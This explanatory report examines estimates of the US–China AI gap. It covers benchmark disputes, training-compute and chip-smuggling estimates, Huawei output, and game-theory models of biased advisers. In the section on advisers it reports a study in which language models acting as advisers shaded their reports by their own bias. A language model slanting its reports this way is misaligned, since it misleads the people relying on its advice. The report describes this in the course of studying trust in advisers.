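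SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example of a benchmark that has lost its value. OpenAI, which developed it, said so in February 2026. The benchmark is a set of about 500 real bug reports, and a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked questions inflate scores and faulty tests lower them, so good models end up with similar scores below 100%. CAISI still used the benchmark in April and found a gap of 7 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, compared with 34 on PortBench.

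CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private. Epoch AI says there is evidence that open-weight models generally do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public ones. Epoch's own index relies on public benchmarks, so Epoch thinks the index may understate the gap.

Because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair or happen to suit American models. There is more reason for doubt because CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who has an interest in the result. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

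CAISI's main reply is that it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. That rules out choosing tests after seeing the results, but CAISI could still have built the list from the kinds of task that Chinese models tend to do badly on. CAISI also replies that it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which is good evidence that it did not lower V4 Pro's scores by running the model badly, but gives outsiders no information about PortBench.

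The stronger defence is that V4 Pro also did badly on tests that are not private to CAISI. The hacking puzzles are public, so a sceptic can download the model and try them, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on them from a subset of the tasks. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model also trailed well behind on UK AISI's separate set of private tests, although a British agency is not neutral from a Chinese perspective.

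### What counts as being behind

Even people who accept every score have to decide what "behind" means, and Epoch AI's work shows how much the definition matters. Its index is uncertain, so Epoch reruns the calculation many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those reruns. By that generous rule, the gap was four months. On the same data, the gap was six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher.

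The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. CAISI compared V4 Pro with American models when V4 Pro came out. Epoch averaged the gap over every day in the period, and the daily gap grows until a better Chinese model comes out.

A gap in points can also widen while the gap in months stays the same, because an eight-month lag amounts to more points when the leading models improve faster. On CAISI's scale, American models gained 261 points between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, more than half the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. Faster progress by the leading models may partly explain why the gap widens on CAISI's scale but holds steady on Artificial Analysis's index, although the two also use different tests.

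All these estimates rely on models that testers can access, and leading American companies do not always release their best ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the difference this makes. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the American models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 41% and 38%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted to selected users, scored 57%. Someone worried about what American intelligence agencies could do would want to count Mythos Preview, while a business choosing a supplier would not. Counting unreleased models is fairer to the leader only if the tester can also access the other side's unreleased models. Z.ai, for instance, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing.

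CAISI and UK AISI give every model the same allowance of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, but this does not account for differences in price. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack in UK AISI's tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra attempts could help a lot with a step that V4 Pro completes one time in twenty, but not much with one it can never do.

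V4 Pro's cost advantage is smaller against a cheaper American model. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, which has a similar ability score, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### After DeepSeek

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI responded that GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench, significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

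Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six probably comes from a change in CAISI's tests. The GLM-5.2 suite left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, and added ExploitBench. On seven of the eight tests that both Chinese models took, their scores were within about two points of each other, and on the eighth, the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher. Statistics offices that change how they measure inflation usually publish both versions for a while so that people can compare them, and CAISI could do the same.

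UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. V4 Pro, five months behind on short tasks, did worse on a long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and a model might stall in one by losing track of a long plan rather than for lack of hacking skill.

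Estimates diverged again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, including a ranking for building the visible parts of websites.

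A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American testers published a much less flattering joint assessment of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, whereas the best models did so in about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it was clearly better than GLM-5.2. The testers called their results preliminary, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

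Fedasiuk and the testers could both be right, since "capability" covers different skills, and a model can be weeks behind at designing web pages but many months behind at breaking into networks.

GLM-5.3 followed on August 14. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an October 30 evaluation that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because that result compares two Chinese models, nobody can use it to estimate the gap with American models in months without American scores from the same test.

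### When the models outgrow the tests

The testing group METR uses a measure that may be easier to grasp than points. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's "time horizon". A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may not take that long.

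This is close to CAISI's approach, but it measures difficulty by the time a person needs rather than by a fitted number, so the result is in a unit that people outside the field understand.

In March 2025 METR estimated the best model's horizon at about an hour, and it has found that horizons grow exponentially. If they doubled every four months, to take a round number, a model four months behind the leader would have half its horizon, and one eight months behind would have a quarter.

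Growth like that makes capabilities harder to measure. Once models match the skilled people who set the standard, comparing them with those people is less useful for showing how much better one top model is than another. Timing experts on jobs that take several working days is slow and expensive. The tasks also need checkable answers, which a lot of valuable research work doesn't have, so scores on that work depend more on the judge.

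Tests that are too easy for the leading models tend to make trailing models look closer than they are. Once the best American models have little room left to improve their scores on a test, Chinese models can still raise theirs, so the measured gap shrinks even if American models are still improving. The best American models had already run out of room on the mathematics contests in CAISI's suite.

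### Error and definition

Some of the disagreement over V4 Pro is ordinary error, and more careful work would bring the numbers together. Random variation between test runs is the smallest part of that error. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of plus or minus 28 points, which is about two weeks' progress at the rate it found for American models, roughly 460 points in eight months.

Differences in set-up are larger and harder to see. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, the software around the model and its token limits. Z.ai's recommended wording for mathematics questions raised scores by 5–10%, and CAISI adopted it. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 21% in its assessment of that model and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. Leaked questions and faulty tests can cause much bigger errors,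 which rerunning the test does not remove.

Most of the difference between estimates of a two-month lag and an eight-month lag comes from how the lag is defined. There is no factually correct answer to whether ARC-AGI-2 should make up a fifth of an intelligence score, whether a tie counts as catching up, or whether to include models that only a few customers can use. A scorekeeper could publish the results under several definitions, which would at least show an official and a lobbyist that they were quoting different measures. It would have to choose those definitions before anyone knew which side they favoured, and keep them long enough to show a trend.

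The relevant estimate of the gap also depends on its purpose. UK AISI cares about the gap in hacking ability because it gives defenders time to fix their systems before anyone can download a model as dangerous as today's best closed ones. For that purpose, the relevant estimate is four to seven months, and how the models compare at mathematics doesn't matter. The argument about chip controls is broader because it concerns what each country could build, including unreleased models, and the chips it has to build them with.

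## How many AI chips there are and who has them

Unlike the capability gap, the number of advanced chips in China does not depend on how anyone defines being ahead. Each chip has a serial number and was sold by someone, but the people with the sales records rarely publish them, so nearly every figure in the debate is an outsider's estimate.

### From chips to training compute

Analysts usually estimate training compute by multiplying four numbers:

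training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, makes a good example because its developer published so much about it. V3 was the base for R1, the model that startled Washington a month later. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first export controls. Each one can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the most the chips could have done is

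2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

An outsider who guessed that utilisation was between 10% and 40% would put the figure between 1.9 × 10^24 and 7.6 × 10^24, a fourfold range. If the number of chips and the length of the run were each also uncertain by a third either way, and all the errors pointed in the same direction, the range would be sixteenfold.

A second method needs no data about the hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 17%. (The chips' peak speed is half as high in 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation for the same run would be about 35%.) This check works only when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount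 of training text, which the leading American companies no longer do.

### What DeepSeek V3 cost

The famous $5.576 million price of V3 comes from the same chip-hours. DeepSeek added the later stages of training, for a total of 2.788 million hours, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million.

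The rival figures are for DeepSeek as a whole. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* says DeepSeek has 50,000 chips, including 10,000 H100s, which American companies could not legally sell to China. A company that has spent $1.6 billion on servers can spend $5.6 million on one final training run, so both figures could be right.

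Both camps had reasons to blur the difference. The claim of a tiny budget was good publicity for DeepSeek and helped people who thought the export controls had failed. The claim of a large hidden stock of chips suited people who wanted tighter controls, as well as American companies that had to explain their own spending. DeepSeek would also have had good reason not to mention any banned chips it had.

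The training run DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that DeepSeek's gains fit known trends. Her *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites research showing that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Outsiders usually estimate that training GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Halving that every eight months gives 3.2 × 10^24, almost exactly V3's figure, though V3 was also somewhat better than the original GPT-4.

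Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the cost of the experiments. As recently as August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* used a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to try to work out what the company could do with its reported compute.

### Chips smuggled into China

The low estimate of 25,000 smuggled chips came from two senior Biden administration officials who spoke to Bloomberg in 2025. They did not publicly explain how they reached it.

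The median estimate of 140,000 covers 2024 alone. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for what each one sells in a year. They drew on news reports and 132 listings from three Chinese online marketplaces. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate their stock.

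The most detailed estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. The estimate combines one method based on sellers inside China with another based on cases outside it.

For the second method, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this for claims that may be false or shipments that never arrived, then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody noticed. For illustration, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 600,000 if investigators catch 25% of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they catch 10%, and under 190,000 if they catch 80%. Epoch AI's central guess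 of about 25% is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

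The two methods gave similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both rely on some of the same cases and news reports. Averaging the two estimates also made the final range narrower than either method's range.

Part of the gap between 25,000 and 660,000 comes from comparing different things. The officials gave a count of chips in mid-2025, while Epoch AI's figure runs to the end of that year and counts a newer, faster chip as several H100s. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, which is close to Grunewald and Fist's figure but still about seven times the officials'. The officials belonged to the administration that wrote the controls and would look worse if chips were getting past them. Nvidia, which wants fewer restrictions, has repeatedly said there is no sign of large-scale diversion. Grunewald and Fist want a bigger budget for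 enforcement, so a high number helps their case.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At roughly the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may not have contained banned chips, but the figure also omits any shipments that smugglers labeled as tea or toys. The total seems very unlikely to have been as low as 25,000.

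### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported. Other estimates for 2025 were much higher:

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer |
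| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| Nvidia, in a report to the US government | 1 million |

At least part of the gap between these estimates comes from measuring different things. Kessler spoke of production capacity, while SemiAnalysis counted units shipped. The nearly 3 million illicit chips that TSMC made for Huawei were dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so Huawei could have assembled well over a million chips without any new dies from China's own factories. But it would also have needed high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies could barely make. That shortage probably explains why the SemiAnalysis forecast that McGuire cites in *China's AI Chip Deficit* was only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

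Epoch AI used the memory shortage to estimate Huawei's chip output for 2026. It began with 750,000 chips of a new type that does not need high-bandwidth memory, a figure from press reports. It then estimated that Huawei's stockpiled, smuggled and Chinese-made memory would be enough for another 750,000. The total of 1.5 million matches the number that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But any error in the estimate of smuggled or stockpiled memory would directly affect the estimated number of chips.

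Official figures changed a lot in six months. In December 2025, while the Trump administration was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, although reports had put its target at 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes only 430,000 910Cs. The high number supported loosening the export controls, whereas the low one had supported the claim that they were working.

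John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the evidence behind the decision. His letter was not neutral either. It says that Huawei talks up its chips, but cites a Reuters article whose headline reports Huawei's chief executive saying that Americans exaggerate them.

Nvidia gave the government its own set of figures while lobbying for permission to sell chips. The Wire China reviewed Nvidia's report and found no new modelling, only estimates from think tanks, banks and firms such as SemiAnalysis. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped design the controls and argues for keeping them.

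The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire calculates that 800,000 Ascend 910Cs would have had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. At the same rate, Kessler's figure of 200,000 would have had just over 1%, and Nvidia's estimate of 1 million for Huawei between 6% and 7%. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei below 4%, and at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its range. The number of Huawei chips matters much more to a Chinese company trying to buy them. Huawei is not the only Chinese supplier. Chan (2026) told Congress that Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips this year.

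### Who holds the records

Somebody has written down most of the missing numbers. The trouble is that few of these record holders have to publish them.

| Holder | What it knows | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia | Who bought each chip first | Revenue to investors, and licence applications to BIS |
| Foundries and memory makers, such as TSMC | How many dies or memory stacks each customer ordered | Revenue to investors, if listed |
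| Server makers and cloud companies | Where the chips are and who rents them | Financial results to investors, if listed, but not customer lists |
| Customs offices | What each shipper declared | Trade totals by broad category |
| BIS | Licences and investigations | Reports to Congress; licence details are confidential |
| Intelligence agencies | Unknown to outsiders | Nothing to the public |

Nvidia can learn more than its accounts show, as it did when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. But Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, which gives companies a reason to do only the minimum checks. Inspections can also fail. Allen, an export-control expert, told Congress that smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

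BIS is not well placed to fill the gap. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and wrote that Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing limit what the bureau can investigate inside China. The bureau has sought help from other countries. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted every shipment of Nvidia chips to the country monitored, according to Fortune (2025).

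A law passed in August 2025 requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on licence applications for sales to blacklisted companies in China and some other countries, but Commerce need not publish the details. Other facts become public when a committee asks. According to Legis1, Kessler's testimony in July 2026 was the first official confirmation that H200s were reaching China. Kakutani wants an annual public report, which would make such disclosure routine.

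The American government came close to collecting data on domestic computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations. They must also be ready to give the Commission the compute figure, but they need not publish it. Neither duty would apply to V3, which has open weights and used about a third of that much compute.

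### What outsiders can see

Satellite images are good evidence that a data centre exists and is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to track Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, starting with land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was complete, and coloured smears on its cooling fans in the images showed that the blades were turning. A second building had cars parked outside by May 2026, and a third had working fans by August.

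The analysts then estimate power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site has to remove. This gives 170 megawatts for the computing equipment. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so the analysts assume two models of Huawei's Ascend, which gives 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At the utilisation of V3's training run, the whole site could repeat that run in about a day and a half, though this probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature.

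The third building alone added 40,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate. If half its racks were empty, the total for the site would be about a third too high, and its fans might look much the same. Images also can't show who is using the chips, what they are used for, or that no other sites exist. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem, and regard satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods such as devices attached to the chips and interviews with staff. These methods would require rival governments to let inspectors in.

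Company filings are more useful for estimating how many chips a company sold than how many it bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. For example, if a company earned $30 billion from chips that cost about $30,000 each, it sold about a million of them. Combining such sources can easily lead to mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures for chip owners, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips ever smuggled into China.

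Procurement notices can identify individual buyers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Its trade records showed 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the total, and the cases are far too few to extrapolate from. Other notices may overstate the total. Tenders and permits for 39 planned data centres in western China listed 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but these plans do not show that anyone has obtained the chips.

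Ordinary trade statistics for chips are even less useful. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips, on net, to match what it uses. The country reports importing only 3%, because most of the rest arrive inside phones, servers and other finished goods.

### Each country's share

Despite this uncertainty, the estimates of national totals agree fairly well. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate from October 2026 puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15%, but it covered only large clusters in a public database. Moolenaar's letter presented that 75% as a share of "the world's AI computing power".

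Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had acquired roughly 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. Adding the lowest estimate of smuggled chips brings China's share to about 7% of the world's total, and adding the highest brings it to about 13%. China's stock would be nearly twice as large under the highest estimate as under the lowest, but the United States would have at least five times as much as China under either. The estimates are therefore precise enough to establish which country has more compute, but not how badly the export controls leak.

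The American lead over China is wider in new production than in existing chips because China has bought and smuggled foreign chips as well as making its own. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

China publishes its own national figure, but it is hard to compare with these. Its official target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10^20 operations a second, in 32-bit arithmetic (Hanso (2025), *More Than Meets the AI*). An H100 is about 30 times slower in 32-bit than in 8-bit arithmetic, so the target would equal about 4.5 million H100s, over twice Epoch AI's estimate for China. But the figure is a target, and it covers a national network that includes ordinary data centres and supercomputers. Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese numbers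 in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems (Federal Reserve (2026)).

None of these totals shows who uses the chips. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips it rents in Malaysia, analysts who count by location assign those chips to Malaysia, and analysts who count by owner assign them to the company that rents them out. Analysts would need the cloud companies' customer records to count by user, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the US government doesn't have those records either.

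## What makes opposing sides believe the same source

Nearly every chip figure in the last section, from the Commerce Department's low estimate of Huawei's output to Nvidia's high one, came from an interested party. Most people can't check such figures, so they have to decide whom to believe. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a listener should believe an adviser who knows more but has a stake in the decision.

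### What an adviser with a known bias can say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled an adviser whose bias the listener knows. Suppose a think tank knows how badly the chip controls leak, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), while Congress initially considers every value equally likely. Congress wants to match its spending on enforcement to the true value, but the think tank wants it to spend as if the leak were 0.1 worse. The think tank can say anything without penalty, and Congress can't check what it says.

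The think tank cannot credibly report the exact number. If Congress took its reports at face value, the think tank would add 0.1 to each one. Congress would expect that and subtract 0.1, so the think tank would add 0.2, and so on until the number meant nothing.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the think tank says only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at t. On hearing "low", Congress picks the middle of the low range, t/2. On hearing "high", it picks (1 + t)/2. If the truth is exactly t, the think tank must not care which word it uses, or it would gain by moving the line. Its preferred response there, t + b (where b is its bias), must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

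t + b = 1/4 + t/2, so t = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the think tank can credibly say only which side of it the truth is on. Congress responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The line falls at 0.3 because a think tank that knows the truth is 0.3 wants Congress to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches 0, so the think tank would always say "high" and Congress would learn nothing. With smaller biases the think tank can use more categories, up to the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the bias. That allows four categories at a bias of 0.04 and seven at 0.01.

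The vagueness hurts both Congress and the think tank. If Congress heard nothing, its average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-word report cuts that to 0.031. The think tank's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if Congress knew the exact truth. A biased adviser would therefore gain by committing in advance to tell the truth. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) examines an adviser in the same setting who commits publicly to a reporting rule before learning the facts, and finds that the best rule is to tell the truth, despite the bias. This is a good theoretical reason for a scorekeeper to fix its methods in advance, even if its staff have strong opinions.

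People who play the adviser in laboratory versions of the game tend to reveal more than the model predicts for someone who cares only about their own payoff, according to *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also gave the adviser's role to eight language models, which mostly reported the true value plus their bias. The listener was a statistical procedure that had seen earlier messages alongside the true values, so it could subtract the exaggeration. Readers could do the same with an institution that published its past estimates next to what turned out to be true, as long as its slant stayed about the same.

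In AI policy, though, the two camps seldom agree on how biased a source is. A reader who puts the think tank's bias at 0.05 could expect its reports to distinguish up to three meaningful categories, while one who puts it at 0.3 should ignore them. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) concludes that biased sources are also less informative when voters don't know what those sources want.

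### When a partisan is more convincing than a neutral body

Under the two-word rule, Congress learns more from "low" than from "high", because the think tank would rather not say "low". The political scientist Randall Calvert argued more broadly in 1985 that a rational decision-maker may do well to seek out advisers who share his or her leanings, even if their advice is no easier to get and has no special value in itself. When such an adviser recommends against the shared preference, the advice is very informative because it is unexpected.

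*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) makes this easy to calculate with a simple model based on Calvert's. Let θ be the net benefit of the chip controls, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. Supporters of the controls lean +0.6, so they would keep them unless θ is below −0.6. Critics lean −0.6 and would keep them only if θ is above 0.6. An adviser with lean a learns θ and says "keep" if it is above −a and "drop" if it is below. A listener who hears "keep" should expect θ to be (1 − a)/2 on average, and one who hears "drop" should expect −(1 + a)/2.

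| Adviser | Adviser's lean | Average θ after "keep" | Average θ after "drop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the controls | +0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Critic of the controls | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The neutral adviser changes nobody's mind. If it says "drop", supporters add −0.5 to their lean of 0.6 and still slightly favour the controls. If it says "keep", critics still slightly oppose them. A supporter who says "drop" does persuade other supporters, because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative, and a critic who says "keep" persuades other critics, but each of these surprises has only a 20% chance of occurring.

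Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser could not reveal. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent* (2020) reached a related result, that someone combining several sources makes the fewest errors by choosing sources fully biased against the outcome that initially seemed more likely.

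The neutral adviser fails here because it gives a verdict. If it published θ instead, supporters would change their minds whenever θ was below −0.6 and critics whenever it was above 0.6. People with different thresholds can all use the same number, while a yes-or-no answer depends on someone else's threshold. An independent scorekeeper should therefore publish the estimated gap between Chinese and American models without judging whether the gap is "safe".

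Another option is a panel with members from both camps. In the example, a supporter and a critic of the controls would agree 40% of the time, and everyone would believe them when they did. The rest of the time they would disagree, and the public would learn only that θ was between −0.6 and 0.6.

Experiments on American voters support the idea that the speaker matters. During the debate over President Obama's health reform, a false rumour spread that the law would set up "death panels" to decide who deserved care. In August 2009, 30% of Americans believed it. The following July, after many corrections, a different poll put the figure at 33%. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, showed people news stories about the rumour with different corrections. A correction from a Republican, who had a political interest in people believing the rumour, made both Republicans and Democrats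 more willing to reject it. Berinsky suggests that non-partisan referees may have less credibility in polarised times than politicians assume.

Most of the benefit from these unlikely speakers disappeared within a week, according to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a brief on the experiments. Repeating the rumour, even to refute it, made it more familiar and so more believable, and that effect lasted. A body that publishes regular figures has an advantage over a fact-checker here, because it can repeat its number every quarter without mentioning a false one.

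In the chip debate, Nvidia has an interest in finding little smuggling. When it inventoried the chips held by the cloud company Megaspeed, it came up tens of thousands short. Its finding is stronger evidence of a problem than the same finding would be from a think tank that wants more inspectors. But no one can rely on companies to produce evidence against themselves. A scorekeeper can build similar credibility by publishing findings that hurt each side in turn, as the Congressional Budget Office does when its estimates embarrass the party that controls Congress.

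### Believing an expert nobody can check

People have reason to believe an expert who shares their interests or who works within a system that makes lying difficult. Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, summarises a model developed with Mathew McCubbins in which a voter must choose between two options. A speaker calls one of them "better" or "worse", but the voter doesn't know whether the speaker knows which option is better for the voter, or whether the two of them want the same outcome.

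Without outside help, a speaker can persuade a voter only if the voter thinks the speaker might know the answer and has more than a 50% chance of sharing the voter's interests. A speaker who shares those interests tells the truth and one with opposite interests lies, so if the chance is below 50%, relying on the message would be worse than guessing.

Lupia and McCubbins then added outside forces that could replace trust in the speaker's motives. One is verification, the chance v that the voter hears the truth whatever the speaker says. If c is the chance of common interests and the speaker certainly knows the answer, the voter hears the truth with probability

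v + (1 − v)c

Suppose the two options seemed equally good at first and mistakes either way are equally bad, so a voter should follow any message that is more than 50% likely to be true. A Democrat who thinks there is a 40% chance that a Republican-run agency shares his interests should believe the agency if the chance of a check is above one in six. If he thinks there is only a 20% chance that it shares his interests, the chance of a check must be above three in eight. Even if he is certain that the agency is hostile, he should follow it if the chance of a check is above one half.

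A penalty for lying is another such force. If the penalty is larger than what the speaker could gain from the lie, even a hostile speaker will tell the truth. A speaker who visibly goes to expense to make a statement also shows that they care about the matter. Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. These people got advice from someone who earned money from either their success or their failure. They followed the advice, and benefited from it, when the penalties or the checks were strong enough.

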